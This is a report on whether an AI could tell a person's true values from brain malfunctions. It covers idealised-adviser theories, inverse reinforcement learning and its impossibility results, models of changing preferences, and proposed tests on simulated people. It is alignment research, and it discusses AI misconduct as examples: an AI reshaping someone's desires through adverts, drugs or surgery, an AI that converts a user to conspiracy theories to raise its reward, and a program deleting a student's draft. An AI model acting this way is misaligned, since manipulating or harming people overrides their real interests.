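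Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that such an adviser could have a personality. According to a review by Kurt Norlin (1995), she thinks that choosing a life, unlike choosing an ice cream flavor, also means choosing what kind of sensibility to have. Someone might, for example, choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he could not prefer one to the other.

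Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may have no authority over the person he advises. A woman who freely tells her friends their faults may lack the empathy to notice how they feel. Her adviser needs empathy to understand her situation, so he may care about things she doesn't care about. She need not obey him, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. The future selves who love cheesecake are very nearly that imaginary self. Murphy compares this to a problem for John Rawls, who based principles of justice on what people would agree to in an imagined situation. Critics asked why such an agreement should bind real people.

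The defenders reply in several ways. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern summarises, argues that an adviser can judge a life accurately without adopting its viewpoint, because knowing what an experience is like is not an evaluation of it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is roughly right, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the point about authority by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser's judgment does reflect something she cares about. Hardly anyone holds adoring cheesecake as an ideal, though some people hold the ideal of becoming wiser, wherever that leads.

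Norlin thinks Rosati has raised difficulties for the idea of an ideal adviser without proving that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about a person's options. A theory could instead use an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. This would separate the cheesecake from the Game of Life, because the hunter-gatherer's brain could learn mathematics, while a desire that no present-day brain can understand would not count as his.

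But this version excludes any value that needs a better brain than ours, so it doesn't help anyone asking whether the cheesecake is such a value. It also must not limit the adviser to what people know in their own time. According to Gwern, Loeb points out that such a limit would make a person's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. A patient in 1800 was better off if the surgeon had clean hands, although surgeons did not yet know it.

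Gwern answers that Sobel demands too much, because Sobel's argument assumes that the adviser must never make a mistake, and any moral system can face a question it can't answer. For example, its user might have to say whether a computer program will ever stop, and no general method can determine this for every program. An adviser who sometimes forgets things or contradicts himself can still be useful. This is a good defence of asking an adviser for practical help, but it doesn't settle what to do with any particular piece of advice, because the cheesecake could be one of the errors.

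### Advisers who go mad or despise us

Sobel also suggests that full information could drive the adviser insane, or lead him to think that people as limited as we are would be better off dead. Gwern dismisses both ideas as anthropomorphism, since a sufficiently powerful mind need not react as a human would. But an adviser enough like the person to speak for them may share their weaknesses. If he is too different to go mad, we need some other reason to think that his preferences are still the person's.

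The idea about death is less alarming than it sounds. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argued that an adviser who had experienced something far better than ordinary life would want to raise the person to his own level. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that he suspected the objection depends on a quirk of human psychology, which is that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain.

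Suppose that being dead scores 0, an ordinary life 10 and the adviser's own life 100. If he counts losses double, returning to an ordinary life is a loss of 90 that feels like minus 180. He might then mistakenly conclude that being dead, at 0, is better. Measured the same way, being dead is a loss of 100 and should count as minus 200. Yudkowsky would remove this way of judging from the adviser because it leads to inconsistent preferences. That seems sensible, but it depends on deciding that counting losses double is a flaw in how people value things.

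Yudkowsky takes a similar view of judging a life by the values a person would have while living it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want his adviser to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants the adviser to judge future experiences by a person's present values, including how much the person now cares about satisfying desires they may acquire later. By that standard, a hunter-gatherer could want his future self to have time for mathematics even if he has no wish to do mathematics now, and we could want our future selves to have plenty of cheesecake. Yudkowsky admits that this does not solve the problem but moves it to how to construct such an adviser.

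If different versions of a person disagree, he favours having them negotiate and vote in a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader asked why this would work for one person's selves when a parliament of different people does not settle whose values are right. In a parliament of 100 future selves chosen in proportion to the forecast, about 80 would support cheesecake, and any whose brains had malfunctioned could vote too.

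### Carlsmith on choosing an idealisation

Carlsmith's doubts carry some weight because he is criticising something close to his own best guess about value. On that view, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. He imagines being advised by galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and to compare it to abstract jazz. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Present-day Carlsmith can at least see the appeal of puppies, and wonders whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

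If a simple robot's programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" in a known place in its code, they could make the robot cleverer and then check that the instruction was still there. People have no such instruction to inspect, and their beliefs, feelings and habits are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to separate these and produce a list of the person's values, so nobody can use that list to check whether the idealisation went well.

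We need something else to determine which way of idealising is right. Full information seems a natural choice because it does not favour any particular value. If a man loves a robot with no feelings, thinking it is a happy puppy, full information would correct his mistake. But if facts can't determine what we should want for its own sake, more facts won't either, and an adviser who knew everything would still have to decide how to weigh one desire against another.

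Another option is to use whatever methods of reflection the person now favours. But people are often torn about these as well, and some would favour a method that locks in their mistakes. One could instead use the methods they would favour after reflection, but that requires already knowing how they should reflect. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. Extra checks don't solve the problem either. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and another ten approved every step, he would still wonder why the process didn't use a hundred copies or run for a billion years.

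The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who takes this view should idealise at all. A watch needs a working battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's approval is what makes a desire a value, it is hard to see why the approving brain has to be healthy. Anyone who insists on a healthy brain seems to be treating approval as evidence of something else, and needs to say what that is. Railton's answer is that what is good for Lonnie depends on facts about Lonnie, but it is easier to say which facts make a drink good for a dehydrated man than which would make cheesecake worth devoting a life to.

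Even an agreed method might produce many different advisers. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets a woman named Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoic philosopher Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have ended up with other values. Ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million different orders, and Railton's conditional requires that the order make no difference in the end.

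Some vagueness is tolerable. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* pointed out that a good definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided, and suggested that two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person prefer one and some the other. Carlsmith agrees that idealised selves can be useful even when they disagree. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. In the cheesecake case, though, most of the future selves agree on the strange desire. Carlsmith mentions that every version of him might come to accept the same harmful idea on the way to full information, and doubts that a theory based on idealised selves could imply that the result was wrong. A fault that eventually develops in every long-lived copy of one brain would have the same effect.

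### Advisers without authority

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better as advisers than as rulers. He likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He also imagines letting it make copies of itself, experiment on its mind and found a civilisation. He would trust the ghosts a good deal at first, but less as they became harder to understand. On this approach, someone could take the cheesecake forecast as advice from a distant and rather doubtful source.

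How far a person should defer to their future selves also depends on what they stand to lose. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that people who are very unsure of their values have much to gain by following the results of further reflection, while people with firm convictions risk giving up something they think worth fighting for. Somebody devoted to their family and work would therefore need a better reason to adopt their future selves' priorities than somebody who had no idea what to live for.

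Carlsmith calls the contrary attitude passive, meaning that a person treats their idealised self's values as facts to discover and obey. Taken literally, this can leave even the idealised self with nothing to go on. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have it. To find out what you should do, you must ask what you would do, but that depends on what you think you should do. The reasoning is circular, so at some point somebody has to choose. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self, because nobody has to accept the values of a person they might become.

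This gives present-day people a good reason not to feel bound by the cheesecake. But Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary, and his view does not show that the future selves are wrong about their own lives. They have been choosing who to be for a thousand years, and if people create their values partly by choosing them, the future selves may have created this value that way. Or a brain malfunction may have changed what they chose, while each choice still felt like their own.

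## Why a person's behaviour does not show which desires are errors

If a person's approval of a desire can't show whether it is a value, an AI could look at the person's behaviour instead. Someone who regularly passes up cheesecake to go to a concert presumably cares more about concerts. Computer scientists have worked on this idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, since about 2000. In this method, a program infers what someone wants from their actions. An AI with a perfect forecast of a person's next thousand years could apply the method to that forecast.

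### Planners and rewards

In this report, preference inference means working out a person's desires from their behaviour. It starts with the person's policy, π, which lists what they would do in every situation they could face, and splits it into a reward and a planner. The reward, R, is a set of numbers for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. A split fits the person if the planner and reward together reproduce their policy, so that p(R) = π.

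The question is then whether the future selves' devotion to cheesecake belongs in R, which would make it one of their values, or in p, which would make it a malfunction.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone never determines how to split a person's policy π into a planner and a reward. This holds even if the AI knows π perfectly and can predict everything the person would do. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

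Suppose a waiter offers Nora cheesecake or fruit, and she always takes the cheesecake. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cheesecake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks cheesecake whatever the rewards |
| Sweet tooth | 0.4 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then picks the higher total |

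The first three explanations use a method that Armstrong and Mindermann give for any policy, and they call such pairs degenerate. In the first, Nora never makes a mistake. In the second, she always does the worst thing she can, and in the third, she wants nothing. The fourth is one a friend might give, that she would be happier with the fruit but can't resist sugar. An AI meant to help Nora would bring her cheesecake on the first explanation and fruit on the second or fourth. On the third, it wouldn't matter which it brought.

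If an AI knows that someone always chooses perfectly, it can learn more about what they want by watching them in new surroundings. But watching Nora in new surroundings can't separate the four explanations of her behaviour, because π already covers every situation she could be in, and the first three recipes work for all of them.

The AI cannot avoid the problem by hedging either. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2, which occurs when the AI gives Nora something worth −1 when she could have had something worth 1. An AI that tossed a coin between the desserts would still lose 1 on average in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take a theorem from earlier work which shows that, whatever the AI does, some reward would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

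### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to exclude the idea that Nora hates cheesecake and always acts against her own wishes, because it seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that fit Nora together produce her policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the degenerate pairs are barely longer than that. To build the rational one, a programmer takes the policy, gives a reward of 1 to the action it chooses and 0 to every other action, and adds an instruction to pick the highest reward.

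Suppose the shortest description of everything Nora would ever do takes 1,000,000 bits. No pair can be much shorter than that, and the three degenerate pairs might take 1,000,100 bits. A sensible account of Nora would also have to specify how much sugar affects her choices, in which desserts and in which moods. If that brings it to 1,050,000 bits, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

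Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They point out that human biases have particular sizes, which a full account would have to list. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in one experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible account therefore seems to contain information that is not in the policy. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account of Nora. The proof covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

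Simplicity would fail even if the unproved step were wrong. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in the best possible account of Nora, the two signs cancel. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer, but in it Nora wants to avoid everything she wanted in the original. A rule based only on fit and length can't tell the two accounts apart.

People work out each other's desires every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say that to do this, people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. The friend who says Nora can't resist sugar is relying on such assumptions and is probably right, but people have much less reason to trust their assumptions about a thousand-year-old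 woman.

### When something takes over a person's choices

An appendix to the same paper describes an AI that changes someone's behaviour through manipulative adverts, drugs or brain surgery. Before the change, the person acts rationally on their own desires. Afterwards, they act exactly like someone who wants whatever the AI chose for them to want. Armstrong and Mindermann pair two possible planners with two possible rewards, and find that three of the four combinations fit the person's behaviour.

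On one account, the person has been rational all along and now wants something new. On another, the change destroyed their rationality but happened to leave them doing exactly what would satisfy their new desires. On a third, they still want what they always wanted, but the AI has forced them to act against it. The remaining combination, a rational person with unchanged desires, is false because their behaviour would then have stayed the same.

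The same three accounts could explain the cheesecake lovers. Their values may have grown, a fault may happen to have made them act on new values they had in fact acquired, or they may still care about their old values but have brains that no longer act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann think any sensible starting assumption would make the first two accounts very unlikely for a victim of brain surgery. But they know about the surgery, whereas an AI reading a forecast of a thousand ordinary years would know only that the behaviour had changed.

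Access to the brain might provide better evidence than behaviour does. In another appendix, Alice plays poker with Bob and matches his bet rather than folding. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that his cards are better. These opposite desires lead to the same decision.

If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it was above half. The other would calculate her chance from Bob's manner and match the bet if it was below half. The programmer could tell them apart this way only if the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance. A human brain has no labels, so even someone with a complete emulation of Alice would first have to work out what each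 pattern of activity stood for.

### Assuming the biases or learning them

Researchers can avoid the impossibility result by assuming something about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. One version of hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

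One program inferred diners' preferences from the routes they took across a small map. In a test, a diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided the doughnut shop. A method that treated departures from the best choice as random noise inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe, because the detour was consistent with avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same routes, 54% also thought the diner preferred the cafe.

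This is a modest success, since both figures are close to even. The comparison with human judges also shows only that the program's assumptions about doughnuts and temptation match people's. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgment. Even human judgment would not be available as a standard for a thousand-year-old's desires, because no judge would have experience of such minds.

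An assumption about bias can also be badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper, works late into the night and still misses the deadline because they underestimated how long the work would take. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

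Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, searching small grids for rewarding squares. Their programs inferred the rewards from these people's movements, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by relying on those inferences. Assuming that people plan perfectly gave 67% on average, and assuming that they plan well apart from random errors gave 80%. Learning how people plan from thousands of examples in which the rewards were known gave nearly 90%. Without those examples, a program that started by assuming near-perfect planning and adjusted that assumption to fit the data got about 86%.

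Learning made the results worse because the neural network only approximated the planner. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact model scored 98%, while the two learned planners scored about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They tested no real people, and they relied on the strong assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

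The program that had no known rewards to learn from also depended on its starting assumption that people are nearly rational. Without that assumption, its main version collected less than 3% of the reward, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves on new grids, compared with 64% with the assumption. So a program can predict behaviour well while revealing almost nothing about what the person wants. The same could be true of an AI that had correctly predicted every slice of cheesecake a person ate for a thousand years.

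A bias can even help an observer work out what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person must choose whether to risk falling into a hole to reach a reward. A rational person avoids the hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the observer doesn't learn which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, and nobody knows what biases people would have at the age of a thousand.

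### Results since 2025

Recent work has weakened some of these assumptions but has not removed the need for them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates that, given the impossibility result, researchers must either assume how people turn desires into behaviour or learn it from data. It does the latter by training a program on behaviour from cases where the rewards are known, which allows for mistakes that nobody has described in advance. Applying this method to the cheesecake lovers would require data on the behaviour of other thousand-year-olds whose values were already known.

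Much of the field still treats people as rational apart from random errors, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which tries to estimate their biases. Even knowing the form of a bias may not be enough to work out what a person values. In 2025 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that when people discount the future hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't determine their rewards precisely enough to identify what would be best for them.

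Another approach is to assume a limit on how bad a person's choices can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a limit, ε, for each person observed and keeps every reward under which their behaviour falls short of the best by no more than ε. Under the sweet-tooth explanation, Nora loses 0.2 whenever she takes the cheesecake, so a limit of 0.1 excludes that explanation and a limit of 0.3 allows it. Observing several people can narrow the set of rewards further, and the paper proves that under certain conditions the method recovers the rewards that would make a perfectly rational person's behaviour the best. But somebody has to supply ε, and to do that for a thousand-year-old they would need to know how far that person's choices might stray from their values, which is much of what the cheesecake question asks.

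People also make mistakes because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer such a person's preferences from their behaviour. In one version of the problem, the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In the other, their behaviour settles into a pattern in which better actions are more likely. They prove that some methods of inference work in these settings, and that in other cases no method can be guaranteed to work.

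Both versions assume that people get better at pursuing what they want, which would make their latest behaviour the best evidence of their values. That is reasonable for someone learning chess. For the cheesecake lovers, it would make their final centuries better evidence than their early life. But their early life would be the better guide if their brains were failing, and the AI is trying to find out whether they were.

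Researchers have also made progress on the older kind of uncertainty, which remains even when people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that an AI can learn how to act in new environments by watching people in sufficiently different ones, even if it never learns the rewards exactly. Varied environments don't solve the problem of the unknown planner, though, for the same reason that watching Nora more doesn't.

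### Rewards that change

All these methods look for one fixed reward, but the cheesecake lovers' desires changed from ordinary ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose desires can change, including through an AI's actions. The person's state of mind at any moment, written θ, includes their beliefs and moods as well as their preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, which can be used to judge any action, including those taken when the person was in another state. The AI's actions affect both the world and the person's next θ.

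In the main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob scores each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores being left alone at −100 and more theories at 100. If the AI scores each step by how Bob feels at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of leaving him alone give 30. The AI will therefore convert him, although he would have hated the idea beforehand.

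If the AI uses only Bob's original desires, it leaves him alone. But that rule would also prevent people from improving on bad original desires, and if Bob had already believed the theories, the AI would work to keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find faults in all of them. They class Yudkowsky's proposal with rules that treat one set of desires as correct and judge everything by it. Such a rule works well if that set is the right one, but the model provides no way to identify it.

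Carroll and colleagues' most relevant example for the cheesecake is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but when she is energetic, she is glad of them and wants to receive them even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers and transitions can produce both recommendations. Similarly, a record showing that people rejected a life of cheesecake at 40 and loved it at 1,000 would look the same whether they had grown like Diana or been led astray like Bob.

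A richer description would arguably separate the two cases, since conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model should ideally include everything relevant, but doubt that anyone could include it all. This is even harder in the cheesecake case, because nobody knows which missing fact would matter.

The model also leaves out states of mind that nobody can reach, since it includes a θ only if some course of action by the AI might produce it. A person aged 1,000 could qualify if technology ever made such lives possible. But the selves in Yudkowsky's proposal know more and think faster than any real person, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could be put in that condition. This matters because they define the desires that go with a state as whatever the best available method would learn from a person in it, and they suggest learning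 these from many people in different states. A researcher could find tired and energetic people to study, but not anyone who knew everything relevant and reasoned without error.

Someone could add an idealised state to the model by hand, but they would then have to write down what a person in that state would want, which is what the extrapolation was meant to discover. Adding a state could also affect what the AI is allowed to do. Under one of the eight rules, the AI acts only if every possible self would like the result at least as much as if the AI did nothing. Each added self therefore gets a veto, and a malfunctioning self would have the same veto as a wise one.

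### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI could learn human values, doubts that people have a single set of true values for an AI to find. He compares values to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well under ordinary conditions but is not a fundamental law of physics. When we say that somebody wants something, we are using a simplified model of them, which may be good for some purposes and useless for others.

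Steiner calls a preference competent if assuming that a person has it is very useful for predicting their behaviour. If you choose two bananas over one in the morning, in the evening and after hearing propaganda against bananas, you competently prefer two. If your answer depends on how someone asks or which argument you heard first, your preference is incompetent, even if you insist that you have it. Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by the number of bits it saves in predicting them, minus the number of bits needed to write the model down. The preferences in the best-scoring model are the person's most competent ones. He considers only models that treat people as having goals and roughly human limits, because otherwise an AI might conclude that people want cancer from the fact that they do nothing to cure it.

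When a reader asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference, Steiner considered the worry that, in the most accurate model, a person might want two bananas except when an AI gives them one. The AI could then never disappoint anybody. He answered that a model's score depends on how well it explains what people do, not what they receive. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can still competently want two, if wanting two explains how they have reacted to getting one.

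### Two models that part after eighty years

Suppose Nora chooses between going to a concert and staying at home with a cheesecake 50 times a year, and she chooses the concert every time for 80 years. In both the constant model and the growth model, a concert is always worth 5 to her. A cheesecake is always worth 1 in the constant model, but in the growth model it starts at 1 and gains 1% a year. After 80 years of growth it is worth about 2.2, still well below 5, so both models predict all 4,000 choices correctly.

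Each correct prediction saves one bit compared with guessing by coin toss, so each model saves 4,000 bits. Suppose the constant model takes 200 bits to write down and the growth model takes 220, because it needs a growth rate. Their scores are then 3,800 and 3,780. The constant model scores higher only because it is shorter, since all of Nora's choices fit both models. The models first make different predictions after about 162 years, when the value in the growth model passes 5. By year 1,000, the value of a cheesecake in the growth model is about 21,000.

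A perfect forecast would settle this disagreement. If it showed Nora at home with a cheesecake every night in the year 1,000, the constant model would be wrong. But a third model, the fault model, would fit the forecast equally well. In this model, a cheesecake is always worth 1 to Nora, and a flaw in her planner exaggerates its worth by a further 1% each year.

| Model | Prediction, year 80 | What Nora wants, year 80 | Prediction, year 1,000 | What Nora wants, year 1,000 |
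|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Concert | Concert | Concert | Concert |
| Growth | Concert | Concert | Cheesecake | Cheesecake |
| Fault | Concert | Concert | Cheesecake | Concert |

The growth and fault models predict the same choice at every age. They are also about equally long, since both include the same 1% a year, the growth model in the reward and the fault model in the planner. The AI therefore can't use Steiner's score to choose between them, however many centuries of behaviour it observes. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, except that here a sensible person might believe either explanation.

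Steiner would not expect the score to settle which model is true. On one of his definitions, a preference is valid only within the range of situations where similarly good models give roughly the same account of what the person wants. For Nora's preference for concerts, that range ends at about 162 years. He thinks there may be no fact about which model is true beyond that point, and he mostly advises avoiding such situations.

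He does allow that people's preferences about how others should interpret them can also provide guidance. Most people treat some of their own habits as addictions rather than things they want. If Nora has always regarded cravings that way, that is a reason to prefer the fault model. But an AI would have to infer these preferences, too, from her words and actions, and they can conflict or fail to cover a case. Nora has probably never considered, for example, a craving that takes 162 years to change a single decision.

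A high score also does not show that a preference is worth respecting. Steiner warns that people may still be vague about something they hold dear and very consistent about something trivial. A fixation such as the future selves' desire for cheesecake could score extremely well, because someone who wants only one thing is easy to predict.

Steiner points out that present-day people, by contrast, may have no competent preference about things they can't evaluate, and suggests that an AI might have an incentive to produce such things. If someone asked Nora at 40 whether her distant self should have all the cheesecake she wanted, her answer might well depend on the wording of the question. An AI that checked its plans only against competent preferences would then find no preference of Nora's that counted against the cheesecake, even if something still seemed to have gone wrong, as Steiner says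 of such cases.

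## Tests an AI could run on a simulated person

An AI with an emulation of Nora could save a copy of her at 40, run it for a thousand years, then rerun the saved copy with something changed. But reruns only produce more behaviour, and behaviour alone can't separate a person's desires from their errors. The AI would have to assume something about how values and faults differ, for example that faults are more likely than values to depend on accidents. With such assumptions, experiments could make one explanation more probable than the other.

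This report proposes the five tests below. Nobody has tried them, since no human emulation exists. Three adapt older ideas. Shuffling the arguments comes from a condition in Railton's theory of the ideal adviser, explaining the desire to an earlier copy comes from Yudkowsky's notion of distance, and reversing a change comes from medicine. Suppose Nora reaches age 1,000 in the first run and values cheesecake above everything else.

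### Shuffling the arguments

An AI could check whether Nora ends up with the same desires regardless of the order in which she encounters arguments and experiences, as Railton's theory requires. It would list the ones she meets in the first run, then rerun the simulation perhaps a thousand times, shuffling their order each time. A love of cheesecake that appeared in 30 of these runs would look like an accident of timing, while one that appeared in 950 would look like a desire she reaches by almost any route.

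There is reason to expect that the order in which a simulated person hears claims will matter. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) mathematically models a listener who hears from a series of people with conflicting aims. A naive listener in the model accepts a causal claim if it is merely possible, and drops it only when someone refutes it. If someone told Nora in her second century that cheesecake prevents despair in the very old, she might build on that claim for centuries before anyone had the evidence to refute it.

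*Ask WhAI* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models that played doctors. Changing which specialists saw a case first changed how later ones interpreted the same data. Early notes in the patient's record remained influential even after new evidence contradicted them, though hiding those notes weakened the effect. An AI could likewise remove one early argument from Nora's simulated life and check whether her later desire about the cheesecake changes.

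But values can depend on timing too. People often marry someone they would never have met if they had moved house a year later, and nobody thinks their love is a fault. If Nora became devoted to the cello in only 30 runs, because she had to hear one before she got tired of music lessons, her devotion would fail the test and still be a value. A malfunction could also pass. If a flaw in her brain makes sweet food slightly more attractive every year, she will end up with the cheesecake in every run, regardless of what she hears or when.

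### Changing the surroundings and the company

The AI could also change Nora's life by moving her to another town, surrounding her with people who hate cheesecake, or adding children every year who grow up to find her tastes ridiculous. If her desire appeared only among one circle of friends, it might be a fad they all picked up from one another. The dullness of a simulated world might have caused the desire if it appeared only there.

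Someone who loves singing in a choir would probably not have come to love it alone on an island, but needing company to develop doesn't make a value worse. A malfunction could pass the test because Nora has the same brain in every setting. Her companions might even make the fault harder to detect. If they were also emulations of people aged 1,000, they could have developed the same fault and so would not find her behaviour odd.

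The result also depends on which worlds the AI includes. Suppose Nora comes to love cheesecake in 90 of 100 pleasant towns and 5 of 100 prisons. Her score is 90%, 5% or about 48%, depending on whether the AI counts the towns, the prisons or both. Almost any value would disappear in some world where people were punished harshly enough for holding it, so somebody has to decide which worlds are a fair test.

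### Explaining the desire to an earlier copy

The AI could test how hard the desire is to explain by restoring a copy of Nora saved at age 40, having her thousand-year-old self explain why cheesecake matters so much, and seeing whether the younger Nora came to agree. The younger Nora would be a more independent judge than the older one because her brain would have none of the faults that developed later.

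She might fail to understand a good value, just as a ten-year-old might not understand why teenagers care so much about romance. More teaching might help, but it would make her somewhat less independent. If she needed 300 years of lessons, her brain would have run for 340 years by the end, and might have developed the fault the AI was trying to rule out.

Nora might also agree for bad reasons. Her older self has known her mind from the inside for centuries and could be extremely good at persuading her. An argument that exploits a weakness she already has at 40 would work on both of them. To check for this, the AI could have equally skilled speakers try to convince other copies of Nora that doorknobs are the most important things in the world. If 60% of the copies accepted the case for cheesecake and 55% accepted the case for doorknobs, the results would mainly show that Nora is easy to persuade.

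### Tracing the desire to its source

The AI would have a complete record of Nora's first run, so it could look for the point where her desire began to grow. It could then rerun her life without an argument she had heard around that time, or with part of her brain held at the settings it had when she was 40. If the desire vanished without the argument, that would suggest a value, whereas its vanishing with that part of her brain held steady would suggest a malfunction.

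Often both the arguments a person hears and the way their brain weighs them would make a difference, because an argument changes someone's mind only after their brain has weighed it. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes a program for simulated debates that separates the two. A participant's position depends on their opening opinion, multiplied by one weight, and on the evidence they accept, with a second weight setting how much that evidence counts. Participants with different weights can start with the same opinion, accept the same evidence and reach the same final position.

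A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen to Nora. She starts at −2 on the importance of cheesecake, where a negative number means she thinks it unimportant. She then hears four arguments in its favour. If her opening opinion counts in full and each argument adds 0.75, she ends at −2 + 3 = 1. If a fault halves the weight of her opening opinion and each argument adds 0.5, she also ends at 1, because −1 + 2 = 1. Without the arguments she would stay below zero in both cases, so removing them would not reveal the fault.

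A malfunction could pass the test in this way. If Nora's brain had lost its ability to notice bad reasoning, the AI would trace her desire to an argument and might never ask why such a poor one had convinced her. A value could also fail the test, because people sometimes come to care about things through changes in the brain. Hormones contribute to new parents' attachment to a baby, and an AI that held a parent's brain at its earlier settings might find much of that attachment gone.

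### Reversing the change

Doctors got some of their best evidence about strange desires by removing a drug or a tumour, and an AI could do this much more precisely. Suppose it found a group of cells in Nora's brain that respond far more strongly to sweet food than they did when she was 40. It could reset those cells, leave her memories alone, and let her live for another ten years. If she lost interest in cheesecake and was relieved, she would resemble a gambler who has come off a dopamine agonist. The AI could also make equally large changes to cells that seemed unrelated to the desire. If those changes also removed it, the first result would be much weaker evidence that the original group of cells was responsible.

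Undoing changes in the simulated brain to see whether a desire disappears would wrongly count against many values. Learning the cello changes the brain, and if the AI undid those changes, the cellist might lose all interest in playing. To avoid mistaking such values for malfunctions, the AI would have to distinguish damage from the changes that learning normally makes, but nobody has seen what learning normally does to a 900-year-old brain.

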